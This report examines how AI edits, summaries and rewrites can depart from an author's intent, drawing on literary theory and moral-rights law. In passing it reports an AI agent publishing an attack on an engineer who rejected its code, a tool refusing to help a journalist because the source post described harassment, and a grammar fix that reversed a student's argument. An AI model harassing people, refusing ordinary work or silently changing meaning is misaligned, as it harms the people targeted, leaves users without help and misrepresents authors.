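# Preserving authorial intent when AI systems edit, summarize or rewrite human works

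## What happens when a model edits, summarizes or translates someone's work

People now routinely ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to correct, shorten, translate or restyle a text that somebody wrote. The new version often keeps the original writer's name, or reaches readers who take it for what the writer said. Authorial intent is what an author meant to say or do with a work, including its claims, attitude, emphasis and intended effect. Literary theorists, copyright lawyers and film-makers argued about how far others may depart from it long before AI, and researchers have begun to measure how far language models do. In this report, the source is the human work given to the AI system, and the requester is the person or company asking for the change, who may not be the author.

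In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that acts online with little supervision, published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh wrote about this on his blog, and on 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica ran a story about it. The story attributed sentences to the blog that Shambaugh had not written. He said in a later post, reproduced by Techdirt, that the quotations "never existed". Ars Technica pulled the article the same day, according to 404 Media, and two days later its editor-in-chief apologized in an *Editor's Note* (2026) for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site then fired the reporter, Benj Edwards.

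According to Edwards, whose explanation Aftermath printed, he was ill and in a hurry when he tried to use an AI tool to list references from the blog post for his outline. The tool refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and got "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words rather than his actual words". The paraphrase went into his notes and then into the article, where it appeared in quotation marks.

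Shambaugh had guessed that the sentences were hallucinations, text that a model makes up. If Edwards is right, they began as a rewording of a real post, possibly a fair one. But even a fair rewording should not have appeared in quotation marks, because readers expect those to contain the author's own words. The New York Times made much the same mistake when it printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation. That case is first on the list that Tobitt (2026) keeps in *AI in journalism* for the trade magazine Press Gazette.

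### Four operations

The everyday words for what a model does to a text overlap, so it helps to define each by what it may change. An invariant is a feature of the source that a task must leave unchanged. Faithfulness is the degree to which an output preserves the task's invariants, so it can't be judged without knowing the task. For example, leaving out half the examples is expected in a summary but makes a translation unfaithful.

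| Operation | What may change | Invariants |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Spelling, grammar and punctuation; wording that is wrong or unclear | Claims, order, emphasis, stance, voice |
| Summarizing | Length, wording, order, most of the detail | Main claims, their relative weight, how firmly the author holds them; no new claims |
| Translating | Every word, along with grammar and idiom | The full content without cuts or additions; stance, tone, and as much of the voice as the new language allows |
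| Rewriting | Whatever the instruction names, such as tone, structure or audience | Whatever the instruction leaves alone, and at the least the core claims and the stance |

Stance here means a writer's position on a question, including how strongly the writer holds it. Changing "probably" to "certainly" changes the stance even though the writer stays on the same side. Voice means the habits of wording, rhythm and self-presentation that mark a text as one person's.

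Users don't label their requests with these terms. "Make this better" could be a request for an edit or a rewrite, and a human editor would ask which. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) observed how people used a chatbot for writing and chose five realistic instructions for an experiment on student essays: general revision, minimal edits, grammar fixes, completing an unfinished essay, and expanding on its ideas. Grammar fixes and minimal edits count as editing under the definitions above. Completion and expansion are the loosest form of rewriting because they add material the author never wrote.

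### How much of this people do

In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp reported for the polling company Gallup that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Writing and editing was the most common use, at 51% of those users, or a little over a quarter of all workers. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that 51% of respondents never use AI to write, down from 60% the previous August, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%.

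Surveys like these combine writing new text with changing existing text, and only the latter raises a question of faithfulness. The best evidence on the split comes from a large study of ChatGPT messages. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's finding that writing made up more than 40% of work-related use between July 2024 and June 2025. That figure covers generating, editing, critiquing, summarizing and translating text. Euronews (2025) reported that most of these requests asked ChatGPT to modify the user's own text.

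That split is more than a year old, and newer releases from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly give rankings. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) found that creating written and visual materials was still the leading work use on consumer accounts, though its share was falling. In August, *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) listed writing, practical guidance and information-seeking as the three leading uses of ChatGPT, which had more than a billion users. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sorts conversations by what they produce. Anthropic (2026) found that about a third end in a written deliverable, such as a document or a presentation. Among work conversations, 20% produced documents and reports, 7% email drafts, and 6% analyses and summaries. These categories don't separate reports written from scratch from those reworked from somebody's draft, so the figures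 give only a rough upper limit on how often Claude reworks existing writing.

There is even less data on summarizing and translating. The closest figure for summarizing comes from Gallup in the second quarter of 2025, when 42% of workers who used AI at least yearly said they used it to consolidate information. Tasks typical of translators and interpreters made up 0.71% of Claude use in January 2026, up from 0.63% the previous September, according to Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026). This share is probably a poor guide to how much machine translation people read, because it excludes dedicated translation services.

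Some of this output is published online. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, examined a random sample of 10,000 webpages collected in July 2026 and found signs that AI had written or substantially edited one in ten of them.

### How a model produces the new version

A language model does one thing over and over. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every word that could come next (strictly, for every token, which is a word or a piece of one). To edit an essay, the software first strings together any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the requester's instruction, and the whole essay. The model computes probabilities for the first word of the answer. The software picks a word, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again for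 the next word. With $s$ for the source, $c$ for the instructions and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the words of the output, the probability of a whole edited essay is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid s, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, s, c).$$

The model has no separate step for copying a sentence, so a sentence stays unchanged only if the model picks the original's next word at every step. Current models are very good at this and can reproduce long passages exactly, but small chances of a change add up over a long text. Suppose a passage needs no correction and the model has a hypothetical 0.5% chance of departing from the source at each word. Over 1,000 words, that comes to five departures on average, and the chance of no departure at all is $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7%. Real departures will be less evenly spread, because each new word affects the choice of the next, so one changed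 word tends to lead to others in the same sentence.

The instruction also shifts the probabilities. "Improve" makes the wording of polished prose more likely throughout the text, not only in its weak spots. Because the model picks words partly at random, the same request can produce a different text each time. For this reason, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated five versions for every pairing of a post and a prompt in their experiments for *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*.

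In an experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to fix the grammar of a student's essay on self-driving cars. The student had concluded that, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". The model wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and leaves the conclusion without a reason. It also dropped the "perhaps" and said America is unready "until we can implement them efficiently", a condition that appears nowhere in the student's passage. The model also had an expert's comments on the essay, which may explain some of the additions, but a grammar fix should not reverse a comparison. This is one example, picked to illustrate a problem, though the study as a whole found shifts in meaning across its set of essays.

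A human copy editor, by contrast, marks up the author's text with deletions, added commas and, where the meaning is unclear, queries in the margin. The author can accept or refuse each change, and everything unmarked stays exactly as the author wrote it. Abdulhai and colleagues describe copyediting norms as calling for small, targeted changes that keep the author's voice.

Software can partly protect a text from unwanted changes. In one method, the model lists replacements (find this phrase, put that one in its place), and an ordinary program applies them to the original file. Text outside the list cannot change, because the model never regenerates it. But a replacement on the list can still change the meaning, even if all it does is delete the word "perhaps". In another method, the model writes out the whole text again, and a comparison program highlights the differences without preventing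 any. This works tolerably when there are only a few changes, but when nearly every sentence is different, the author is in effect proofreading a new essay.

Neither method works for summaries and translations, which are supposed to keep hardly any of the original wording, so checking them means comparing meanings. Researchers often use embedding similarity, which scores how close two texts are after a model turns each into a list of numbers, or they test for entailment, which means checking whether one text must be true if another is. If every sentence in a summary follows from the source, the summary has added nothing, but it may still have left out what the author cared about most.

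### Who asks, who wrote, who reads

How much harm a changed text does depends a lot on who asked for the change and who sees the result. Authors who want help with their own writing are in the strongest position, because they can require their approval before the text goes out. How closely they check it before approving varies. Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's tool for more independent work, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt.

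Tsirtsis and colleagues imagine a social media user who drafts a mild post, "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students", and presses a button marked "Improve my post". LinkedIn offered a feature of this kind for more than two years before dropping it. The software returns a call to "embrace the potential of AI" and revolutionize education, which the user finds more engaging and publishes. The word "might" reflected the user's actual position, and readers will credit the user with an enthusiasm that came from the software. But the user read the new version and adopted it, much as a politician adopts a speechwriter's line, so it's not obvious that anything has gone wrong. That depends largely on whether the user noticed the difference, which readers can't tell from the published post.

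Readers who have AI transform someone else's text for private use don't consult the author, and usually don't need to. Asking a chatbot to reduce a long article to three sentences is roughly equivalent to skimming it. The practice is still common enough to matter. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% used chatbots to get news. The danger is that private versions are seldom marked as altered and can later be shared or reused, as when Edwards wrote his article from his private outline notes.

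Platforms and publishers also put transformed texts in front of the public. YouTube generates summaries of videos from their transcripts, and X has an "Explain this post" button that supplies AI-written context for other people's posts. The company writes the instructions, and neither the author nor the reader may see them. One slanted summary can reach the whole audience. A publisher may also misuse an author's name. *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a journalist's accusation that Cleveland.com published an AI article under her byline without her knowledge. Many countries protect authors against such treatment through moral rights, which are non-economic rights to be named as the author and to object to distortion or other harmful changes to the work (the right of integrity).

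Authors, requesters and readers want different things. Authors want readers to understand what they meant, including the qualifications, and want credit or blame only for what they wrote. Requesters want speed, brevity or a text that more people will click on. Readers want something short and clear that they can rely on, and they usually want to know whose words they are reading. These wishes often agree. When a writer works in a second language, for example, the writer, editor and reader all gain from corrected grammar. The wishes conflict when a scientist considers caveats essential and a hurried reader would happily lose them. They also conflict when the owner of a work thinks a changed version will sell better, which is how film directors came to fight colorization, the adding of colour to black-and-white films. Sometimes the author wants to use AI and others object. Tobitt notes that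 the Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT in editing, against the site's policy.

Author and reader may also each use a model without the other knowing. Liu and colleagues study this arrangement, in which a sender has an AI system expand a position into a full argument and a receiver has an AI system reduce the argument back to a position. Only the sender knows the original position and only the receiver knows the final one, so neither can tell whether the two match unless they talk.

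## What an author's intention is and how a text shows it

Most people who edit, shorten or translate a text can't ask the author what it means and have only the text to go on. Critics and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what such readers can learn about the author's intention, and whether they should care. The debate was mainly about poems and novels, so not all of the arguments apply to an email or a report. But anyone who rewrites another person's sentences has to take a side, even if only by habit.

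Intention here usually means a plan in the author's mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* explains that some philosophers who follow Wittgenstein instead locate it in the purposeful structure of the work, where a close reader can see it. Both groups mostly accept that the work is the best evidence of what its author intended.

### The case against asking the author

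The modern dispute starts with *The Intentional Fallacy*, an essay by a literary critic and a philosopher that first came out in 1946 (Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1954). It argues that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. A poem shows what the poet was trying to do if the poet succeeded. Otherwise, a critic can find the intention only outside the poem, in letters or conversations, which are evidence of something that never got into the poem.

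Wimsatt and Beardsley illustrate their view with a John Donne poem that says "moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares". A scholar who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy took this as the earth's motion around the sun. They point out that this motion is smooth and constant, while Donne's lines describe something frightening that has already happened, since people are reckoning "what it did and meant", so he means an earthquake. Readers can settle the question with dictionaries, grammar and the surrounding lines, and knowing what Donne read only misleads them. Wimsatt and Beardsley would not even accept a living poet's reply to a letter asking what a poem meant, because "critical inquiries are not settled by consulting the oracle".

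Irony is the hardest case for critics like Monroe Beardsley, who hold that a work's meaning doesn't depend on what its author intended. In 1702 Daniel Defoe published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, a pamphlet that called for harsh treatment of Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. Many readers took it at face value. The critic E. D. Hirsch objected that only Defoe's intention seems to make the pamphlet ironic. Beardsley replied that readers must be able to understand irony, so there is no reason to call a work ironic if its author can't imagine anyone taking it that way. This reply rules out irony that nobody could detect, but it helps less with Defoe's pamphlet, because readers could see the irony once they learned that the anonymous author was a Dissenter himself.

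Wimsatt and Beardsley make one exception for practical messages, which include most of what people hand over for rewriting. Such messages, they write, are "successful if and only if we correctly infer the intention". An email that asks for a deadline extension has failed if the recipient doesn't realize it is a request, however well it reads. Their essay therefore doesn't justify ignoring what the writer of a memo was trying to do. It does offer a reason to leave the words of a poem alone, because nearly everything said or implied in a successful poem is relevant, and a paraphrase that drops any of it is likely to lose something that matters.

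### Authors' meanings and readers' meanings

Hirsch defended the author in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), where he separated meaning from significance. Meaning is what the author intended, and significance is what a reader makes of the work by applying it to something else. In *Interviews*, a collection from Intentism, a group that defends intention in art, the philosopher William Irwin illustrates the difference with a radical political reading of an artwork whose maker held opposite views. People may find the reading valuable, but they wrong the artist if they present it as the artist's own. A rewrite under the author's name attributes its content to the author, so on Hirsch's terms an editor may not present significance there as meaning.

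Hirsch thought that words alone settle very little about meaning. Irvin (2006), in *Authors, Intentions and Literary Meaning*, reports his example that "My car ran out of gas" could also mean that a Pullman railway carriage dashed from a cloud of argon. In his view, somebody must have meant one or the other. But if words mean whatever their author meant, no author can misuse a word. A gardener who wrote "cauliflower" while thinking of broccoli would have written about broccoli. Irwin accepts this, arguing that writers can intend only what they believe, so nobody can change a word's meaning on a whim. A milder reply is that such slips do little harm because readers can usually spot them from the rest of the text. Irvin doubts that this works for short texts. If William Carlos Williams had meant peaches by "plums" in his short poem about eating them, readers couldn't tell from the rest of the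 poem.

A copy editor who changes "righteous indigestion" to "righteous indignation" assumes that the writer meant one thing and that the words mean another. There would be nothing to correct if Hirsch were strictly right that a text means what its author meant, and the editor would have no reason to choose "indignation" if the author's intention didn't matter. Even an edit this small relies on both the author's intention and the meaning of the words, which seems to me a fairly serious problem for accounts that recognize only one of them.

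Also in 1967, the French critic Roland Barthes took the opposite view to Hirsch in *The Death of the Author*. The essay (Barthes, 1967) opens with a sentence from Balzac's story *Sarrasine* that describes a castrato disguised as a woman and praises "her sudden fears, her irrational whims". Barthes asks whether the speaker is the deceived hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the author professing literary ideas about femininity, or the received wisdom of the time. He answers that we can never know, and later explains that in writing "it is language which speaks, not the author". For Barthes, a text gets its unity from its destination, the reader, and the birth of this reader requires the author's death.

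Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of Roland Barthes' 'The Death of the Author'* (2021) raises the obvious objection to Barthes, that we can try to understand what Keats meant by his words and still respond to them as readers of our own time. Barthes's essay suggests an answer. He writes that critics treat a text as "explained" once they have found the Author, so letting the author back in would close the text to other readings again. But this is a complaint about critics' habits, and it doesn't show that authors' intentions don't matter. The philosopher Stanley Cavell, whom *A plea for intention* quotes, asked why theorists should conclude that intention counts for nothing merely because others had spoken as though it were everything.

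Barthes's question about who is speaking in Balzac's sentence is still a good one for a rewriter to ask. "Balzac thought women fearful and irrational" and "The hero was charmed by her fears and whims" are both tidy paraphrases, but each attributes the view to one person, while the original leaves open whose view it is.

### Carroll, Levinson and the best guess

The American philosopher Noël Carroll did much to revive the appeal to authors' intentions in interpretation. *Art, Intention, and Conversation* (Carroll, 2001) starts from the observation that we ordinarily try to work out what a speaker intends to say, and that historians do the same with the dead. A companion essay, *Interpretation and Intention* (Carroll, 2001), describes actual intentionalism as the view that interpreting art is continuous with this ordinary practice. Carroll rejects the extreme form, in which a work means whatever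 its author says. He defends a modest form, in which the author's intention fixes the meaning only where the words can support it. He also has a moral reason, and *Literary Intentionalism* (Kubala, 2019) quotes him asking readers to recall their own indignation at being "recklessly misinterpreted".

One objection to comparing reading with conversation is that readers only listen, as they would to a monologue. Carroll's own reading of Jules Verne answers this fairly well. He holds that Verne meant *The Mysterious Island* as an anti-racist novel, but that its portrait of Neb, a docile and childlike former slave, is racist anyway. Carroll uses Verne's intention to understand what Verne was doing, and then disagrees with the result.

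A dilemma about evidence is harder to answer. If we can work out a text's meaning without the author, we don't need the intention. If we can't, we can't check whether the author managed to put the intention into the text. Carroll's allies reply that many texts remain ambiguous after close reading, and that an intention succeeds if it fits the text well enough, or if informed readers can grasp it. Fit has to mean more than an absence of contradiction. Otherwise Agatha Christie could have made Hercule Poirot a Martian in disguise just by announcing it, since nothing in the novels rules it out. Irvin asks why the author should get to settle a real ambiguity by announcement, when a competent author would have fixed the sentence. An editor who can reach the author can send a query and get the sentence fixed. Otherwise, it is safer to leave the ambiguity in.

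The philosopher Jerrold Levinson's theory, hypothetical intentionalism, is closer to the position of someone who has only the text. It holds that a work means what an appropriate reader would have the best reason to think the author intended, given the public facts about the author and the work at the time. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food. An informed reader concludes that Swift was attacking heartlessness towards the poor. On Levinson's theory, that is what the work means, even if Swift intended something else.

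Suppose the author's diary then turns up and proves the informed reader wrong. Carroll thinks it odd to stick with a hypothesis we know to be false. Levinson replies that the diary shows what the author meant, but the reader's best hypothesis still gives the work's meaning. *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism* (2025), an essay in the British Journal of Aesthetics, supports Levinson by denying that it is arbitrary to exclude authors' pronouncements, though it finds that the theory has difficulties with what is true in a story. Puolakka's *The Relevance of Authorial Intentions* (2014) agrees with Carroll that public and private evidence can't be cleanly separated, since libraries acquire private letters.

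For rewriting, I'd draw the line elsewhere, because Levinson's reply works much better for a dead poet than for a living colleague. If a colleague objects that a summary gets her position wrong, telling her that an informed reader would have made the same mistake doesn't answer her objection. The summary will carry her name, and readers will take it for what she meant. Levinson's rule for ties is also risky. When two hypotheses about an author's intention are equally likely, he prefers the one that makes the work artistically better, so a rewriter who regularly followed this rule would make authors seem cleverer than they were.

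### What it means and what kind of thing it is

Levinson distinguishes semantic intentions from categorial ones. A semantic intention is to mean something by a text. A categorial intention is that people take the text as a certain kind of thing, such as a poem, a novel or a satire. In *A Modest Proposal*, Swift's wish to condemn the treatment of the Irish poor is semantic, and his wish that people read the pamphlet as satire is categorial. The categorial intention affects how we read every line of the pamphlet. Similarly, a shopping list only names groceries, but the same list may mean much more if it is intended as an experimental story.

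Levinson gives the author's actual intention more authority over what kind of work something is than over what it means. In his interview with Intentism, he says that intentions about meaning (semantic intentions) often fail because the artist lacks skill or luck, or because the material is hard to work with. An intention about the kind of work (a categorial intention) fails only when the artist is confused about the category, as when someone offers a pile of bricks as a symphony. He admits that the distinction isn't always clear, because meaning partly defines some genres.

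Kubala argues that both rival camps in the debate over interpretation let an author's successful intentions about title, genre, and large-scale allegory, allusion and irony decide what the work is. On either theory, a reader who doesn't realize that *The Pilgrim's Progress* is a Christian allegory can't interpret it acceptably.

The evidence for what kind of work a text is often lies outside its sentences. Levinson lists artists' statements, catalogue entries and titles as examples. Someone who pastes three paragraphs into a message without the headline or the magazine's name leaves out much of this evidence. A person who then mistakes *A Modest Proposal* for economics could write an orderly summary of its costs and benefits that is accurate line by line but misrepresents the work as a whole. Levinson also took part in the philosophers' debate over colorized films, which was partly about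 the kind of work involved.

### Which of the author's intentions?

Scholarly editors have to apply these theories when they print one text of a work that survives in several differing manuscripts and editions. The English bibliographer W. W. Greg gave them a method in *The Rationale of Copy-Text* (1950–51). He separated substantives, the wordings that affect the author's meaning, from accidentals, such as spelling and punctuation. Printers changed accidentals freely at each reprinting, so Greg advised editors to follow an early text for these. He also advised them to adopt later changes of wording that the author had probably made, so the edited text may not match any single document.

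Fredson Bowers extended the method to nineteenth-century American novelists, and G. Thomas Tanselle defended it as a search for the author's final intentions. These could differ from the author's last revisions. Herman Melville cut criticism of missionaries from *Typee* for the revised American edition of 1846, under pressure from his publisher. Tanselle and his fellow editors restored the passages because they judged that Melville had given in rather than changed his mind. People who click "accept all" on an editor's changes may also be giving in, or they may have been persuaded.

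Tanselle also distinguished two kinds of revision. Horizontal revision improves a work as the author already conceives it, while vertical revision changes its purpose or character so much that it becomes another work. This distinction is close to the one between editing and rewriting, and it doesn't depend on how many words change. W. H. Auden's poem "September 1, 1939" contains the line "We must love one another or die". For a 1955 anthology he changed "or" to "and", which turned an appeal into a statement about mortality. He later dropped the poem from his collected verse. Auden meant each version when he wrote it, and a reader of the first couldn't have predicted the second.

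Wimsatt and Beardsley allow that an author who revises may better achieve the original intention, but only in the abstract sense that the author wanted to write a better work. They conclude that the author's "former concrete intention was not his intention". If so, "what the author really wanted" is a poor guide for anyone else trying to improve a draft, because almost any improvement would satisfy it.

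In *A Critique of Modern Textual Criticism* (1983), Jerome McGann challenged the search for an author's intended text. He argued that a text's authority is social, because works reach readers through publishers, editors and printers, and authors often write with that process in mind. Lord Byron, whose poems McGann edited, relied on others for his punctuation, so removing their punctuation would restore a version he never wanted anyone to read. Tanselle replied that the text a publisher issued and the text an author wanted are both proper objects of historical study, and that interest in one doesn't rule out the other.

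McGann's point supports some editing, since many writers want somebody to fix their commas, but not all do. Emily Dickinson's first editors regularized many of her dashes in 1890, and later editors restored them. An editor may not be able to tell from a page of unusual punctuation whether the writer wanted it corrected, as Byron did, or kept, as Dickinson seems to have.

### "Brutus is an honourable man"

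In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Brutus lets Mark Antony speak at Caesar's funeral on condition that he doesn't blame the killers. Antony tells the crowd that "Brutus is an honourable man". He then lists Caesar's kindnesses, and after each he repeats that Brutus called Caesar ambitious and that Brutus is honourable, so that by the fourth time "honourable" is an accusation.

Now suppose that someone tidies the speech for clarity and cuts the repetition:

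> Brutus, a man of recognized integrity, considered Caesar ambitious. Caesar, however, brought ransom money into the treasury, wept for the poor and refused the crown.

This version is fluent and would probably pass a test of entailment, since everything in it has a basis in Antony's words. But it sounds like a balanced assessment of Caesar by someone who respects Brutus. The irony came from repeating that Brutus is honourable as the evidence against it piled up, and a routine edit for style removes that repetition.

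Spelling out the irony doesn't work either, because Antony means to accuse Brutus while still being able to deny it. The paraphrase "Brutus is a murderer and no man of honour" conveys Antony's attitude correctly, but it breaks his promise to Brutus and takes away the crowd's chance to reach the conclusion itself.

Readers don't need Shakespeare's diary to find the irony. Wimsatt and Beardsley could find it in the pattern of the lines, and Levinson's informed reader would find it too. A citizen in the crowd also hears it and shouts back, "They were traitors: honourable men!" If Antony had given the tidy version, the citizen would have had no phrase to repeat.

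## The right of integrity and its application to AI output

A court that hears a complaint about an altered work has to settle disputes about the author's intention that critics can leave open. In most countries the complaint relies on the right of integrity, which has been in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, since 1928. Judges developed the right in cases about cut television programmes, decorated sculptures and remixed songs, so applying it to a chatbot's output takes some care.

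### What Article 6bis requires

The right of integrity appears in Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes online. Authors may object to any "distortion, mutilation or other modification" of their work, or any "other derogatory action" that affects it, if the result "would be prejudicial to his honor or reputation". A claim therefore requires a work with an author, a change or other derogatory action, and harm to the author's honour or reputation.

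The first element is easy to satisfy. The Convention covers "every production in the literary, scientific and artistic domain", though not news of the day or bare items of press information. An essay, a blog post or a long personal letter will normally qualify, but a two-line email rescheduling a meeting probably won't, because national laws also require some originality.

The second element can cover a use that leaves the work intact, because member countries added the words "other derogatory action" in 1948. That year a Hollywood film about Soviet spies, *The Iron Curtain*, used music by Dmitri Shostakovich and three other Soviet composers. The composers objected to the film's anti-Soviet message, although nobody had distorted their music. A New York court rejected their claim, partly because it was unsure what standard to apply. A Paris appeal court ruled against the film's distributor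 in 1953.

Article 6bis doesn't mention intention. Delegates to the 1928 conference considered protecting authors' "moral interests", but common-law countries such as Britain objected, and the conference settled on the narrower "honour or reputation". An edit can therefore reverse what an author meant without infringing the right. A grammar fix reversed the comparison in the student's essay on self-driving cars, for example, but to establish infringement she would have to show that the new sentence made her look bad.

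Articles 8 and 12 give authors control over translations and adaptations, but many authors transfer these economic rights to a publisher. The right of integrity also applies "even after the transfer of the said rights", under Article 6bis. If a publisher that owns a writer's back catalogue uses a model to modernize all of it, the right of integrity may be the writer's only remaining ground for objection.

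### The author's view and the evidence of harm

Article L121-1 of the French Intellectual Property Code gives authors a perpetual and inalienable right to respect for their name, authorship and work. It doesn't mention honour or reputation, so French judges start from the author's own view of the work, and the author needn't prove that anybody else thinks less of it. Huston v La Cinq, the best-known case on colorized films, comes from this tradition.

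Even in France, authors and their heirs don't always win integrity claims. Francis Poulenc's opera *Dialogues des Carmélites* ends with nuns going to the guillotine one after another. In a Munich production, the director Dmitri Tcherniakov had the heroine rescue the nuns and die alone. The heirs of Poulenc and of Georges Bernanos, who wrote the underlying text, sued over a video recording. A Paris appeal court found that the staging distorted the opera, although it left the words and music unchanged. In 2017 France's highest civil court overturned that ruling because the appeal court had not explained why the authors' right should outweigh the director's freedom of expression, and the heirs lost the rehearing.

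Canadian law requires prejudice to honour or reputation. In *Snow v Eaton Centre* (1982), a Toronto shopping mall had tied red Christmas ribbons round the necks of sixty geese sculpted by Michael Snow. Snow said the ribbons made his naturalistic work look ridiculous, and compared them to earrings on the Venus de Milo. The judge held that the test leaves room for the author's own judgement "so long as it is reasonably arrived at". Other respected artists agreed with Snow, and the judge ordered the mall to remove the ribbons. Snow didn't have to show that shoppers thought less of him or that his prices had dropped.

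A Canadian federal court was stricter with the novelist Doric Germain in *Prise de parole v Guérin* (1995), a case whose facts are closer to what a language model does. A schoolbook publisher had printed a heavily shortened version of one of his novels without permission. Germain testified that the result had shocked him, and the court accepted that the changes were substantial. But his claim under the right of integrity failed because he knew of no ridicule from colleagues or the press and no complaints from readers. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, unless Snow's fellow artists supplied the outside support that Germain lacked.

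The English decision in *Confetti Records v Warner Music* (2003) requires the most evidence. Warner had released a garage track called "Burnin'" with a rap over it, and the composer, Andrew Alcee, complained that the rap referred to violence and drugs. The UK statute calls a treatment derogatory if it amounts to distortion or mutilation "or is otherwise prejudicial to the honour or reputation of the author". Mr Justice Lewison read "otherwise" to mean that a distortion must also harm the author's honour or reputation, although Alcee could argue that distortion alone was enough. He found no evidence of harm. Neither side had called an expert on phrases such as "shizzle my nizzle", which he treated as practically a foreign language, and Alcee had offered no evidence about his own reputation. On this approach, an author who objects to an AI edit needs proof that the passage changed and evidence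 of how readers understood the changed version.

The Delhi High Court took a much broader view of harm in *Amar Nath Sehgal v Union of India* (2005). Sehgal had made a bronze mural for a government conference hall. In 1979 the government moved it to storage, where parts went missing. The government argued that it owned the mural and the copyright. The court held that the author's special rights survive such a transfer, and that destruction is the most extreme form of mutilation because it reduces the body of work on which an artist's reputation rests. It ordered the government to return the remains and pay 500,000 rupees. AI rewriting usually leaves the original intact, so this reasoning applies best when the new version replaces it, such as when a website overwrites its archive.

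Monty Python won *Gilliam v ABC* (1976) even though they had no right of integrity. The American network ABC had cut about 24 minutes from three half-hour programmes to fit in advertisements and remove material it thought offensive. In one sketch, a father gets carried away while listing words that sound "woody" or "tinny", and his wife empties a bucket of water over him. ABC cut the middle of the sketch, so viewers saw him suddenly soaked without seeing why.

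The federal appeals court said that American copyright law didn't recognize moral rights, but it ordered a preliminary injunction on two other grounds. The group had kept the copyright in its scripts, and its contract with the BBC gave nobody permission to make such cuts after recording. ABC had also probably broken the Lanham Act, a trademark statute, by presenting a mutilated version as Monty Python's own work. One of the three judges, Murray Gurfein, thought ABC could resolve the second complaint by labeling the dispute version as cut without the group's approval. The Supreme Court has since undermined the Lanham Act ground by holding in *Dastar v Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) that the "origin" of goods under the Act means whoever made the physical product. An American writer with the same complaint today would do better to rely on copyright and the contract.

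### Exclusions and waivers

The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989, and Congress concluded that existing laws on contract, defamation and unfair competition already gave authors enough protection. A year later it passed the Visual Artists Rights Act, which creates a right of integrity only for paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs produced for exhibition. The work must exist in a single copy or in a signed and numbered edition of at most 200. The Act excludes books, newspapers, films, electronic publications and anything made for hire, so it does not protect a writer whose text a model has rewritten. Other countries cannot easily force the United States to do more, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property leaves out the rights in Article 6bis.

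The right of integrity in British law covers texts, with some large exceptions. Section 80 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines a "treatment" as any addition to, deletion from, alteration to or adaptation of a work, "other than a translation of a literary or dramatic work". A novelist therefore can't object to a translation as derogatory treatment, however badly it misrepresents the novel. A novelist who still owns the translation right can refuse permission or set conditions, but one who has sold it depends on the contract. The Act doesn't settle what happens when a "translation" also drops a chapter or adds a moral. An author could argue that the cuts and additions are separate treatments, and the argument seems good, since they aren't part of turning one language into another.

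The Act also excludes work written for a newspaper or magazine. A columnist can't use the right against her own paper for printing a distorted version of her column, whether an editor or a model rewrote it. Employees also have little protection unless they are named in the work.

Authors can also waive the right. In Britain, a signed document can waive it for one work or for everything the author writes in future, and the Act does not rule out informal waivers under ordinary contract law. Canada allows waivers too, and publishers in both countries often ask for them. The American statute requires a waiver to name the work and the uses it covers. Article 6bis doesn't say whether an author may waive the right.

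French courts refuse to enforce a general waiver of the right of integrity given in advance. The songwriters behind "On va s'aimer" ("We're going to love each other") had signed away broad powers to adapt the song, and the restaurant chain Flunch then used it in an advertisement as "On va fluncher". In 2003 France's highest civil court held that authors can't give someone else, in advance, full power to decide which changes are acceptable. By the same logic, a publishing contract clause permitting "any AI adaptation" would be weak in France, though it might well hold in Britain.

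### Is a summary a change to the work?

The easiest case is an AI edit that keeps most of the author's sentences. It adds, deletes and alters text, so it is a treatment under British law and a modification under Article 6bis. An abridgement made by cutting is also covered, as Germain's was, although he lost on the question of harm.

The right of integrity is harder to apply to a summary written entirely in new words. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas and facts, so a short account of a book's argument is arguably a new text about the book. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on human-written summaries in 2010, after two newspapers sued Perlentaucher, a website that sold short digests of their book reviews. The court held that anyone may summarize a review in their own words, but that a digest that borrows the reviewer's most distinctive phrases can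 infringe copyright. The ruling concerned copying and did not decide when a summary distorts the original.

Article 10 of the Convention doesn't give a general permission to summarize. The English text permits quotations "in the form of press summaries", but this is a rather loose translation of the French *revues de presse*, which means collections of quotations from several papers. The French text prevails where the versions differ.

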